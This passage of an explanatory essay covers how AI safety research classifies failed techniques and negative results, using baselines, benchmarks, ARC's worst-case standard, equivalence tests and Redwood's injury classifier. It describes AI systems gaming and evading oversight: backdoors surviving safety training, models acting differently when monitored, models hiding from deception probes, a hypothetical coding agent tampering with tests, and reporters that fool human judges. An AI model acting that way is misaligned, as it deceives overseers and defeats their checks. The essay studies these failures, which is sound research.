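# How AI safety research classifies failed techniques and negative results

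## What counts as a failed or negative result

AI safety research develops methods for keeping AI systems from causing harm, and many of these methods fail. Researchers classify the failures by how the experiment came out, how the method broke down, and what caused the failure. The cause matters because a method that failed due to a programming error deserves another attempt, while one whose central assumption is false probably does not. Readers can't tell which of these happened from a report that says only "it didn't work".

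Safety training for language models provides an example of a negative result. Developers reward a model for answers that human raters prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback), train it on samples of helpful, harmless and honest answers, and train it again on prompts written to provoke bad behaviour. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) cites a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which these methods together were not enough to remove a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave if and only if its prompt contains a particular trigger. Such a model shows no sign of the problem on other prompts.

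Each of those kinds of training is a safety technique, meaning a method of training, testing, inspecting or constraining an AI system to reduce harmful behaviour. The backdoor exposed a failure mode. Dung and Mai use this term for any circumstance that gives a technique a more than negligible chance of not keeping a system safe, and they hold that every technique has some. A technique can therefore have failure modes without having failed. For instance, methods that steer a model by editing its internal representations might fail if dangerous behaviour does not correspond to any stable pattern inside the model. This is a failure mode even if nobody has found such a model. Other researchers use the term for the symptoms of a breakdown. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026), a study of training intended to help AI agents resist attacks, lists worse detection of attacks and frequent false alarms as the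 failure modes shared by two defences.

A verdict of failure also needs something to compare the technique with. That is the baseline, the simpler or existing method that a new one has to beat. Baselines can be embarrassingly simple. Borji (2017), in *Negative Results in Computer Vision*, recalls that in 2015 a program that captioned a photograph by copying the caption of the most similar photograph on file outperformed the best purpose-built captioning systems. In safety work, Anthropic used a baseline in August 2026 to score methods for correcting faults such as deception in a model. The score is the share of the gap between the baseline and perfect performance that a method closes:

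(method's score − baseline score) ÷ (perfect score − baseline score)

Suppose the baseline behaves safely in 60% of tests and the new method in 90%. The method has closed 30 of the 40 points between the baseline and 100%, or three quarters of the gap. The same result would have closed none of the gap if the baseline had also scored 90%.

Some people object to the word "failed". An independent researcher who published *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)* (2025) received complaints that negative, trivial or inconclusive results still show something and should not be called failed. The researcher titled the next instalment *My minor AI safety research projects Q3 2025*. The complaint has some merit, since a project can miss its goal and still produce an informative result, but "minor" is even less informative about what went wrong.

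### Definitions from machine learning

The most exact definitions come from machine learning at large. In *Position*, which calls for the field to publish more of its negative results, Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) define results by the null hypothesis, the assumption that an experiment tries to overturn. In empirical machine learning, they write, the usual null hypothesis is that a proposed method does not have significantly better predictive performance than existing methods on a relevant subset of problems. "Significantly" means by more than chance would readily produce. A result is positive if the experiment allows the researcher to reject this hypothesis and negative if it does not, and neither term implies praise or blame. Failing to find a difference is not the same as showing that there is none, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out.

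Karl and colleagues divide negative results into two types. A "novel method" negative result occurs when someone proposes a method that does not beat the current ones. An existing-method negative result occurs when someone shows that an established method performs worse than expected, for example by repeating an old study or finding a condition in which the method fails.

One example of a negative result about an existing method is the vanishing gradient problem, which Bengio and colleagues analysed in 1994. A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a summary forward. To train it, an algorithm works backwards from the error at the end and calculates how much each earlier step contributed. This correction signal, called the gradient, changes by some factor at every step on the way back. If the factor is 0.9, then after 100 steps the signal has shrunk to 0.9¹⁰⁰,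 or about 0.00003 of its original size, and the network learns almost nothing from the beginning of the sequence. The networks still worked on short sequences. Bengio and colleagues had found a limit on a method that people were already using, and had explained its cause. In 1997, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced a design called long short-term memory to address that weakness.

The example does not quite fit the formal definition, however. The null hypothesis usually concerns a newly proposed method, and a result is negative when it fails to reject that hypothesis. Anyone who shows that an established method falls short has succeeded in showing something. Such a result is negative only relative to what people expected of the method. This is closer to Borji's definition, in which a result is negative when an experiment or model does not turn out as expected or a hypothesis does not hold.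 He excludes work that is unfinished or done wrongly, which he calls "no result". His definition covers both of the kinds that Karl and colleagues describe, but it depends on somebody's expectations, so an outcome that surprises one research group may be what another predicted.

*Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (2026) adds that a negative result is more than the absence of an improvement, and that its value depends on whether the question mattered, whether others can reproduce the conclusion and whether the researchers examined other explanations. These are sensible criteria for judging the value of a negative result, but they do not establish whether a result is negative.

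### Why safety research strains these definitions

Predictive performance is an imperfect measure, because a medical model can score well on its developers' test data and still be no help to a doctor. Karl and colleagues cite a review by Roberts and colleagues of machine-learning models for detecting COVID-19 or predicting its course. The reviewers found 2,212 relevant studies, examined the most promising 62 in detail, and judged none of the models clinically useful.

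The difficulty is greater for safety techniques, and much of it comes from the phrase "a relevant subset of problems", because the problems that matter most are often hard to put in a test set.

Some kinds of misbehaviour are very rare. If a model misbehaves on one request in 10,000, a test of 1,000 randomly chosen requests has about a 90% chance of finding nothing, yet a service that handles ten million requests a day would produce about a thousand cases daily. A new technique that cut the rate tenfold, to one in 100,000, would improve the model's average behaviour by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, which is too little for most benchmarks to detect. A researcher who tested the usual null hypothesis on an ordinary test set would therefore record a negative result for a technique that works very well. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake, because safety training that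 leaves a backdoor in place can look like a complete success until someone types the trigger.

Other relevant problems are caused deliberately. Unlike the fixed images in a standard recognition benchmark, an attacker can adapt to a safeguard by studying it, looking for inputs it handles badly and sending only those. Average performance over a fixed set of examples may therefore be a poor measure of the harm a determined person could do. The choice of test conditions matters even without an attacker. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) reports experiments on groups of interacting language models in 16 languages, and concludes that safety demonstrated in English does not reliably carry over to other languages. A developer who tested only in English would have a result that was accurate for English but misleading about the product as a whole.

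Researchers design many safety techniques with future systems in mind. Dung and Mai list conditions that could defeat several techniques at once, and one is that a technique provides safety only up to some level of AI capability. Nobody can test for this before a system of the relevant capability exists. Researchers can test the technique on present models and argue about how far the result extends, but two people may accept the same measurements and still disagree on whether the technique has failed.

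Failure is also harder to define for safety techniques than for predictive models, because predictive performance is a single quantity, while a technique that improves safety can make a system less useful. In *The Autonomy Tax*, the defended agents raised many false alarms, and between 36% and 99% of their tasks timed out, compared with 13% to 50% for agents without the defence. Attack detection also fell by 45 to 56 percentage points, so this case is unusually easy to classify as a failure. If the defences had caught more attacks, someone would have had to decide whether the improvement justified the lost work.

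### The same event can be positive and negative

In safety research, one person often builds a safeguard and another tries to break it. Whether an experiment's result is positive or negative then depends on which of them reports it, though both can agree on the data. The designer's null hypothesis is that the safeguard stops harmful behaviour no better than the baseline does. The tester's is that a new attack gets past the safeguard no more often than existing attacks do. If the attack succeeds, the tester rejects the null hypothesis and has a positive result, while the designer has an existing-method negative result because the safeguard performed worse than expected.

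A negative result is often also a discovery. In 2014, Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples, in which tiny changes to an image can make a neural network misclassify it, even though the network classified the original correctly. Karl and colleagues count this as an existing-method negative result because it exposed a weakness in networks that were then state of the art. For the people who found it, and for the many researchers who have since published stronger attacks, it was an ordinary discovery. The backdoor experiment was likewise both a negative result for safety training and a demonstration that backdoors can survive it.

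A single working attack proves that a safeguard can fail. A tester who spends a month attacking the safeguard and never gets through has shown only that certain attacks, carried out by a certain person, did not succeed. This is a negative result for the tester, but the designer cannot count it as a positive one, because no number of unsuccessful attacks proves that the safeguard cannot fail.

A count of "negative results" in safety research means little unless the person counting states whose claim each result contradicts. Whose claim failed also matters for publication bias, the tendency for a study's publication to depend on its results, because a tester may publish a broken safeguard as a success when its designer would have left the same result unpublished.

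### Three questions about a failure

Once the claim is clear, we can ask about a failed technique's outcome, mechanism and cause. The outcome is what the experiment showed about the claim. The mechanism is how the technique broke. The cause is why it broke, which may be poor execution, a repairable fault in the technique, or an approach that could not do the job.

In a hypothetical example, a company worries that its AI coding agent will sometimes tamper with the tests that check the agent's code. An engineer trains a smaller model as a monitor to read each of the agent's actions and flag tampering. In a trial with 100 planted cases of tampering, the monitor catches 70, and the baseline, a simple keyword search, catches 72.

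The outcome is a new-method negative result because the monitor did not beat the baseline. The engineer looks for the mechanism in the 30 missed cases and finds that the monitor responds to words such as "skip" and "bypass" but overlooks tampering that uses more ordinary language. *The Autonomy Tax* describes a real counterpart, attributing the failures it reports to models that had learned to react to trigger words instead of the meaning of an attack. The engineer traces the cause to the training examples, all written by one colleague who used the same few words in nearly every one. More varied examples might well fix the monitor.

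The same result can have a different cause. The monitor might have caught the same 70 cases because the agent had spread its tampering over many steps, each harmless on its own. More varied examples would not help then, because a monitor that reads one action at a time cannot detect a pattern that exists only across actions. The engineer would need a different design. Someone who knew only the score of 70 to 72 could not tell which situation she was in, and might abandon a good idea or spend another six months on a hopeless one.

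AI safety research seems to have no general scheme, even in work published in 2025 and 2026, that classifies its failed techniques by outcome, cause and mechanism. The closest schemes come from outside the field or cover only part of it. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, proposes three types of failure for science as a whole: flawed methodology, a sound experiment with a null result, and cases where nobody can tell which of these occurred. This scheme combines outcome with one kind of cause and omits mechanism, and Lee calls it "preliminary and untested". Wang (2026), in *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch*, offers more detailed categories for failed attempts by automated research systems. One field records the degree of failure, with values such as "contradicted", "partial" and "inconclusive", and another the layer where it arose, such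 as the implementation or the method. These fields correspond fairly well to outcome and cause, while a free-text explanation covers the mechanism. *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (2026) separates valid runs that brought no improvement from invalid runs, such as those where the program crashed. This distinction is useful, but it applies to individual runs of machine-learning code and was not designed with safety in mind.

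Within safety research, Dung and Mai come closest to classifying failures by mechanism, applying seven failure modes to seven techniques. They mainly consider techniques that try to make a model safe through its training or design, and set aside monitoring and safety evaluations. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* covers much more, with about 800 links, and its compilers say they also track things that "didn't pan out". But they group the material by research agenda, such as debate or unlearning, rather than by kind of failure.

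## What a safety technique must do to count as a success

Suppose a company's chatbot gives harmful answers to 4% of the requests in a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions and a fixed way of scoring the answers. An engineer trains the chatbot to check every request against the company's rules before it answers, and the rate falls to 1%. A tester who has studied this rule check then finds a wording that gets past it. A theorist describes a chatbot that would carry out the check and still do harm, although nobody has seen one. Finally, a colleague runs the benchmark on a larger chatbot without the rule check, and its rate is also 1%.

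Safety researchers could accept all of this and still disagree about whether the rule check is a success. Some would require only that it beat the baseline, which it does. Others would require it to survive attacks designed for it, to have no plausible counterexample, or to improve safety by more than a better model would have done anyway, and it fails all three of these tests.

### Beating a baseline on a benchmark

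Most empirical machine learning papers compare a new technique with a baseline on a benchmark, and the engineer does well by this standard. On Anthropic's score, the rule check closed three quarters of the gap between the baseline and perfect behaviour.

Benchmarks take few resources to run, and anyone with access to the model can repeat the test. But a score may not measure the property the benchmark is named for. For example, sparse autoencoders, a tool for inspecting a model's internal representations, looked less useful once researchers judged them on practical tasks.

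Several speakers at a workshop in July 2026 described problems of this kind, according to *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary by its host, the research organisation FAR.AI. Stephan Rabanser of Princeton pointed out that engineers in aviation, nuclear power and car-making never certify a system on a single accuracy figure. He proposed judging AI agents on consistency, robustness, predictability and operational safety. By those measures, reliability has stayed almost flat over recent generations of models, while accuracy has climbed steadily. The models cope well with faulty tools but can still fail when a request is reworded. The engineer's benchmark will miss this weakness if it contains only one wording of each request.

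The time a model spends thinking can also distort its score. Noam Brown of OpenAI gave the example of a cybersecurity test on which GPT-5.5 scored 82% and its predecessor 79%, although GPT-5.5 was far better in use. The older model had thought for longer, and the real gap appeared when Brown plotted the scores against thinking time. He wants developers to test models on a range of computing budgets and extrapolate, because a model that looks harmless when tested with little computing power may be dangerous with more.

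Models may also behave differently during a test. Lu Wang of the University of Michigan gave models instructions that conflicted with their own values, and compared how often they complied when monitored and when apparently unmonitored. She found a wide gap across different models, which grew as the stated chance of monitoring rose. Changyi Li of Fudan University reported that models that look safe under normal conditions stop behaving safely when a scenario puts them under pressure, and that stronger models sometimes do worse. A benchmark's answer key can also be flawed. Experts write and grade biology benchmarks, but the latest models match or beat them on many of these, so Samira Nedungadi's group at SecureBio AI has begun asking models to predict the results of real experiments that nobody has published.

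FAR.AI's summary gives no sample sizes for these results, so they are better evidence that the problems exist than of how large they are. But any one of them could mean the engineer's 1% is too low.

### Surviving attacks designed for the technique

Security specialists want to know what happens when somebody who understands a technique tries to defeat it. A defence that has been tried only against old attacks may have passed a weak test. The rule check fails this standard because the tester studied it and got past it.

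The engineer could fairly point out that the rate has fallen for most customers, who are not attackers. That matters if the company wants fewer accidents, but it doesn't help if the company has promised to stop people who are determined to misuse the chatbot. The tester should also try the same attack on the original chatbot. If it succeeds equally often there, the rule check adds no protection against this attacker, but if the check cuts the attack's success rate from nine in ten attempts to half, it has some value even though it "failed".

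Training can also put pressure on a safety technique. Some researchers detect deception with probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and developers can penalise a model during training whenever a probe flags it. Chris Cundy of FAR.AI told the *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* that heavier penalties mostly teach the model to hide, either by justifying its cheating or by shifting the activity that the probe reads. A probe that worked on a finished model may therefore stop working once developers train against it. In some settings, though, the penalty did produce honest work from a model that would otherwise have cheated.

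Hardly any technique survives unlimited effort, and a strict pass-or-fail rule would reject safeguards that make an attack take ten times as much effort. A pass can also be misleading. FAR.AI's own testers now rarely find a complete way through the defences of the leading proprietary models, but they usually find that every layer of protection fails except one, so a single new attack could break the whole system. Someone who recorded only that the system survived would miss this and count the broken layers as successes too.

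Measuring how much effort an attack takes avoids some of these difficulties. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, described a technique called Deep Ignorance, in which developers remove text about biological weapons from a model's training data. Anyone who downloads the finished model can train it further to try to restore the knowledge. Doing so took more than ten times the effort needed to undo any other method. The result allows a comparison with techniques that are easier to break, though it does not show that Deep Ignorance is unbreakable. Biderman also says the method suits only a narrow range of knowledge, since the dangerous material has to be self-contained, hard to reconstruct from what remains and safe to leave out.

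### Having no plausible counterexample

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works mainly on theory, has used a much harder test. It rejects a technique as soon as anyone can describe one plausible case where it fails. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains this worst-case standard with a story about a diamond.

An AI system guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a planned sequence of actions and predicts what a camera will show. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out a plan whose video looks good. But a video of a safe diamond can look exactly like a video from a camera that a thief has tampered with. The predictor must in some sense contain the information that the tampering would happen, or it could not have predicted the video, but the video doesn't show it.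 Christiano and colleagues want to train a "reporter", an extra part of the network that answers questions honestly using the predictor's information.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* treats the research as a game between a builder, who proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker, who looks for a case where the method fails. The builder might start by training the reporter on simple cases where people are certain what happened, and hope that it will also be honest about complicated ones. The breaker replies that two different reporters would do equally well on the simple cases. One translates the predictor's information into human terms, while the other works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. Training might produce either, and the reporter that imitates people would describe a stolen diamond as safe if the thief had left a convincing fake.

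The builder next proposes that a person operate the machinery, try to fool other people, and then label the video truthfully. The breaker imagines a reporter that reasons as well as anyone could with human concepts. It would spot any trick a person might devise but miss one that depended on physics unknown to humans. The builder adds AI assistants to teach people the physics. But acquiring knowledge by training a network may take much less computation than doing science that people can follow, so the assistants could need far more computation than the system they are supposed to check. ARC counts this as a failure because it wants a solution that needs only slightly more resources than an unsafe system would.

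For a counterexample to count, the breaker must argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong and that the model knows this. The builder can defeat a counterexample by showing that it contradicts itself, but not by objecting that it is merely unlikely. Christiano describes such a contradiction in *My research methodology* (2021). He had imagined an AI that simulates the world in atomic detail, then noticed that this is impossible when the computer running the simulation is part of the world. A milder version of the story still worked as a counterexample, so he kept looking for a better technique.

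The rule is this severe because a technique might work on human-level AI and break down soon afterwards, before anyone has time to develop another. Christiano also thinks the worst case may be easier to study, since it takes less time to think of one way for an algorithm to fail than to find out how it behaves in practice. He put the chance of finding a technique with no plausible failure story at 25–50%. He also thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work would matter.

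Critics have called the standard too severe and too reliant on theory. According to *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, the usual game allows any counterexample "no matter how improbable", but the builder can instead argue for a probabilistic conclusion and state the assumptions that make a given failure unlikely. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* objects to Christiano's later theoretical work, arguing that progress in deep learning has been empirical and has often come from crude tricks and intuition. ARC conceded in *Prizes for ELK proposals* that its counterexamples may or may not come up in practice. I find the probabilistic version more useful for deciding what to deploy, because a company needs to know how likely a failure is, not only that someone can imagine it.

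ARC has since moved some way towards probabilities. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one of its researchers describes a plan to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and to train it until the estimate is acceptably small. The estimate would come from the model's internal workings, because a very rare catastrophe might never appear in a test. The plan still doesn't rely on observed good behaviour, but it replaces a yes-or-no verdict with a number. So far ARC can make such estimates for simple networks with random inputs, and it has spent little time on the kind of data a real chatbot receives.

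The theorist raises the same kind of objection to the rule check as the breaker. A chatbot might learn to approve any dangerous request that the people labelling its training data would have thought safe, and it would look perfect to them. Under the worst-case standard, this possibility means the engineer has to start again. The objection doesn't justify removing the rule check from the company's present chatbot, but it is a good reason not to rely on the check in a system much more capable than the people who trained it.

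### Improving safety by more than capability would

Even a real improvement may not be an achievement of safety research, because more capable models do better on many tests, including some that people call safety tests. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) named their paper *Safetywashing* after the practice of presenting such general improvements as progress on safety. They want safety research to produce gains beyond those from ordinary development, and they examined which benchmarks could show them.

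They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. After putting the tests on a common scale, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This combination explained 70.8% of the variation between the models. Each model's capabilities score is its position on that combination:

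capabilities score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

Here B is the table of rescaled test results, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and PC₁ is the list of weights.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capabilities score and by their results on each safety benchmark, and compared the rankings. A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings are identical, −100% means that one is the reverse of the other, and a figure near zero means that they have little to do with each other. For comparison, the capabilities tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. The researchers treated anything below 40% as low. A higher score always means a safer model in these results:

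| Benchmark | What a model has to do | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answer questions about long passages (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognise everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| ANLI | Handle sentences chosen because they fooled earlier models | 81.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoid common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Give answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
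| Discrim-Eval | Treat groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoid American stereotypes | 28.5% |
| GCG | Refuse harmful requests with computer-generated text attached | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behave ethically in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Avoid repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lack knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

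Scores on about half of the benchmarks in the study correlated closely with capability. A developer could raise its TruthfulQA score just by training a larger model, and then claim that the model had become more truthful. More capable models were also more sycophantic and knew more about weapons, so greater capability did not make the models safer overall.

The results also bear on whether to use fixed or tailored attacks. AdvGLUE adds typos, paraphrases and other distractions to an ordinary language test. Its correlation with capabilities was 65.5%, compared with 61.7% for the ordinary test, so the distractions did little to make it a separate test of robustness. Attacks such as GCG, which searches for a string of text that will make a model comply, gave much lower correlations. But these were still transfer attacks, which people develop in advance and reuse on other models, rather than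 attacks designed for each model in the study.

Sometimes a small change in the scoring decides what a benchmark measures. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. One common measure, the Brier score, adds the calibration error to a second term that depends on accuracy. For a group of answers in which a model is right with probability p and claims confidence c, the two terms are:

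(p − c)² + p(1 − p)

A model that claims 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time gets a Brier score of 0.24, while one that claims 90% and is right 90% of the time gets 0.09. Lower scores are better. Both models have a calibration error of 0, so the second scores better only because it is more accurate. On one large set of exam questions, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across models, while a measure using only the calibration error had a 20.1% correlation.

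This is good evidence about the benchmarks, but it doesn't settle whether any particular technique works. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation with capabilities doesn't guarantee a good benchmark. One that scored models at random would have a correlation close to zero. A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful for testing a technique. If an engineer tests the same model with and without the technique, a larger model can't explain any difference in the scores. Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score may be adequate for this purpose, but they argue that people ignore such precautions once a benchmark becomes popular. They cite Google DeepMind, which reported a bias test as a measure of safety even though the test's creators had included it only for comparison and its correlation with capabilities was 76.8%.

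A high correlation may mean that a benchmark measures the wrong thing, but it may also mean that somebody has solved the problem. A very successful technique might make safety improve automatically with scale, which would raise the correlation. Ren and colleagues would count that as a success and have researchers move on to other problems. The *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* summary mentions a recent paper in which LawZero reports that the system it is developing, which is supposed to reason without pursuing goals, becomes more honest as it becomes more capable.

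The correlations were measured on models available by mid-2024, including Llama-3 70B, and may be different for current models. Ren and colleagues expected this and recommended regular reassessment. Their broader claim that capability is not safety has held up better, since Li reported in 2026 that more capable models refuse obviously harmful requests more reliably but are also better at finding loopholes when the harm is part of a realistic task.

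"Safetywashing" also concludes that "alignment theory" is a counterproductive guide to research, which puts the paper at odds with ARC. It argues that long verbal arguments are bad at predicting which benchmarks track capability, and its results support this. However, Christiano and his colleagues at ARC mostly argue about how future systems could fail, and correlations among 2024 models can't show whether they are right.

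The larger chatbot reached 1% without the rule check, so the engineer has not shown that the check adds any gain beyond what greater capability brings. The next step is to add the check to the larger chatbot. If the rate falls from 1% to 0.25%, the check reduces it beyond what scale alone achieves. If the rate stays at 1%, the check will be redundant once the company upgrades. The check may still be worth having until then, since it is probably cheaper than a larger model and does not add the larger model's extra knowledge of weapons.

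### Hubinger's four criteria

A technique can make a system safer and still be so expensive that nobody uses it. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) therefore judges complete plans for building advanced AI on four criteria, which cover cost and usefulness as well as safety. He considers all four necessary.

A plan meets the outer alignment criterion if we would like a model that really pursued the objective developers train it to pursue. It meets the inner alignment criterion if training will in fact produce such a model, rather than one that does well in training while pursuing something else. Training competitiveness means that a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could carry out the training without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness means that the finished system can do the work people want advanced AI to do.

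Hubinger applies the criteria to a plan that trains AI agents in a simulated world where cooperation and honesty are rewarded, and then has people inspect the agents for deception. The plan might fail on outer alignment, because agents could follow human instructions only to acquire resources. On inner alignment, he thinks inspection could plausibly catch an agent that had learned a flawed substitute for the intended objective, but would probably miss one that was trying to deceive the inspectors. Training in a complicated simulation could be very expensive compared with training a language model. It may also be hard to build a simulation that teaches everything people want an advanced system to do.

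Without the competitiveness criteria, no plan could beat doing nothing, which can't directly cause a catastrophe but doesn't stop anyone else from causing one. The criteria's weakness is that two people could apply them to the same plan and reach different conclusions, because they are questions rather than tests, and Hubinger's answers often depend on facts that nobody knew in 2020, such as how well inspection tools would work.

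### Does the field reward the wrong successes?

Researchers also need jobs and grants, which may affect which standard they try to meet. Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, argues that the field mostly rewards work on easy problems, whether or not they matter. He compares the field to a drunk man who lost his keys in a park but searches under a streetlight because he can see better there.

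His explanation begins with two imaginary newcomers. Alice spends a few months on ARC's problem of eliciting latent knowledge, comes to understand why it is hard, realises she is making no progress and moves to another subject. Bob works on debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. He produces small but tangible results, so he continues and his funders keep paying him. Bob has clearly made progress on something, but it is very hard to measure whether that progress matters for human survival. After this has happened enough times, most of the people left in the field are like Bob.

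Wentworth adds that newcomers tend to flinch from a hard problem as soon as they see no way to approach it, and then find reasons to work on an easier one. He blames recruitment through student clubs, and thinks the field needs people with roughly the technical skill of a physics PhD. Ren and colleagues, who take the opposite side in the argument about theory, describe a related incentive to présent capabilities work as safety work, which can appeal to funders.

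In the most direct reply, a later reviewer of Wentworth's essay argues that much of this supposed streetlighting is correct prioritisation, because researchers who have no way to make progress on an important problem may do more good on a less important one. The reviewer also accuses Wentworth of getting checkable facts wrong, including the technical background of people in MATS, a training programme for new safety researchers. The reviewer quotes Leo Gao, who makes the separate point that most work in many fields is bad, partly because of bad incentives, but a few people do good work anyway. A second reviewer likes Wentworth's account of the incentives but doubts that researchers have to attack the central problem directly, arguing that people with good judgement can also make progress by following their curiosity.

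Wentworth's model can't establish his conclusion by itself. He admits that the easy problems could be the right ones, but he assumes they are not and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments. Still, the replies leave much of the model unrefuted. Gao's point about bad work does not answer the complaint that the field rewards the wrong work, and tractability is a good reason to choose an easier problem only if progress on it helps with something that matters. Bob would have to explain what his results on debate are useful for, and a higher benchmark score would not be enough.

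The dispute may become more pressing if AI systems take over some of this research. In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, Carlsmith considers how difficulties in evaluating such research could hinder its automation. An automated researcher credited only for beating baselines could produce thousands of results like the rule check.

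## Classifying by outcome: inconclusive failures and demonstrated negative results

When a test doesn't show what a researcher hoped for, the technique may help less than expected, do nothing useful or make matters worse. The test may also have been too small to tell. Each possibility calls for a different decision, so it helps to sort results by outcome before asking how or why a technique failed.

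Suppose a model gives harmful output 0.40% of the time. Its developer has a technique that might halve this rate, lowering it by 0.20 percentage points. Before testing it, the developer decides that a reduction of less than a quarter, or 0.10 points, would not make the technique worth using. After the test, the developer calculates a 95% confidence interval for the reduction, a range of plausible values from a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated tests.

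| Outcome | What the test has shown | Example of an interval for the reduction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The technique met its goal | 0.22 to 0.30 |
| Partial success | It brought a worthwhile benefit but fell short of the goal | 0.12 to 0.18 |
| Inconclusive failure | It did not demonstrably help, but a worthwhile benefit is still possible | −0.11 to 0.23 |
| Demonstrated negative result | Any benefit is too small to be worthwhile | −0.05 to 0.06 |
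| Harmful effect | It made the model worse | −0.20 to −0.08 |

Some results fall between these classes. An interval from 0.05 to 0.15 would show that the technique helps, but not whether it helps enough. The class also depends on the developer's thresholds. A developer who cared about a reduction as small as a tenth, or 0.04 points, would have to call the interval from −0.05 to 0.06 inconclusive.

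### What a non-significant result leaves open

The inconclusive interval in the table comes from a trial with 10,000 outputs from the untreated model and 10,000 from the treated one. The untreated model fails 40 times and the treated model 34 times, so the observed reduction is 0.06 points. The standard error measures how much this figure would vary from one trial to the next:

standard error = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

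Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of outputs. The standard error is about 0.086 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the observed reduction, so it runs from about −0.11 to +0.23.

The interval includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant. But it also includes 0.20, which means the technique might halve the failure rate. A developer who reported that it "had no effect" would be claiming far more than the trial can support.

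This mistake is very common, at least in psychology. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology*, examined the discussion sections of 599 articles from ten journals. They estimated that 76% to 85% of the articles that discussed a non-significant finding took it to mean that there was no effect. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* recommends that researchers give the interval, point out that it includes values of practical importance, and call the data inconclusive.

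A larger trial can settle the question. Suppose the developer collects 100,000 outputs from each model and finds 400 failures without the technique and 395 with it. The interval now runs from about −0.05 to +0.06. With ten times as much data, it is about a third as wide, because the width shrinks with the square root of the sample size. A reduction by a quarter is no longer plausible, and the developer can drop the technique with some confidence.

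*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains how to turn this reasoning into a formal test. An ordinary test can reject the null hypothesis of no difference, while an equivalence test can reject the hypothesis that there is a difference large enough to matter.

The usual version consists of two one-sided tests. The developer sets bounds at −0.10 and +0.10 points, then tests separately whether the data are compatible with a reduction of 0.10 or more and with an increase of 0.10 or more. In the larger trial, the observed reduction of 0.005 is more than three standard errors from either bound, so the developer can reject both possibilities. In the smaller trial, the observed reduction is only about half a standard error below +0.10. If the technique really cut failures by a quarter, a reduction that small or smaller would occur about 32% of the time, so the developer can't rule out an effect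 of that size.

A developer can replace the two one-sided tests with a check of whether a 90% interval lies entirely between the bounds, which gives the same result when each test uses the conventional 5% error rate (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026, *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*). For the larger trial, that interval runs from about −0.04 to +0.05. A developer who only wants to know whether a worthwhile benefit is still possible can skip the test for an increase.

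Choosing the bounds is the hard part. Tomek and colleagues say there is no universal rule, though some fields have conventions. To show that two versions of a drug are equivalent, for example, researchers need a 90% interval for the ratio between them that lies within 0.80 to 1.25. A safety researcher has to argue for a bound case by case, since a 10% reduction may not matter for rude replies but probably would for usable weapon instructions. Lakens advises researchers to set the bounds in advance. Someone who has already seen the interval can pick bounds that give the answer they want.

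An equivalence test can also demonstrate a negative result when the effect is not zero. With a million outputs from each model, failure rates of 0.40% and 0.38% would differ significantly, but the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference would lie below 0.04 percentage points. The technique would have a real effect that was too small to matter to this developer.

### Redwood Research's injury classifier

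A project by Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation founded in 2021, shows how hard it can be to classify a project by its outcome. The researchers wanted to build a system that, as far as they could tell, never did one particular bad thing. They thought it would be the first deep learning system to avoid a hard-to-define catastrophe with extremely high reliability, and that they would probably have to invent new methods to build it.

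The experiment used injuries to fictional characters as a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote the next one, which was not allowed to introduce a new injury. A second model, the classifier, scored how likely each proposed sentence was to contain an injury. The system kept generating sentences until the classifier accepted one, so it failed whenever the classifier accepted a sentence that introduced an injury.

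Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, describe how the team tried to eliminate these failures. The researchers first trained a classifier on 166,210 story snippets that contractors had labelled. They then used adversarial training, which means searching for inputs that a model gets wrong, adding them to its training data with the right labels, and training it again. They did this in three rounds:

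- Contractors wrote snippets by hand that described an injury but received a low score from the classifier. This gave 1,492 training examples.
- GPT-3 paraphrased those snippets, and contractors labelled the paraphrases that got past the classifier. This added 12,514 examples.
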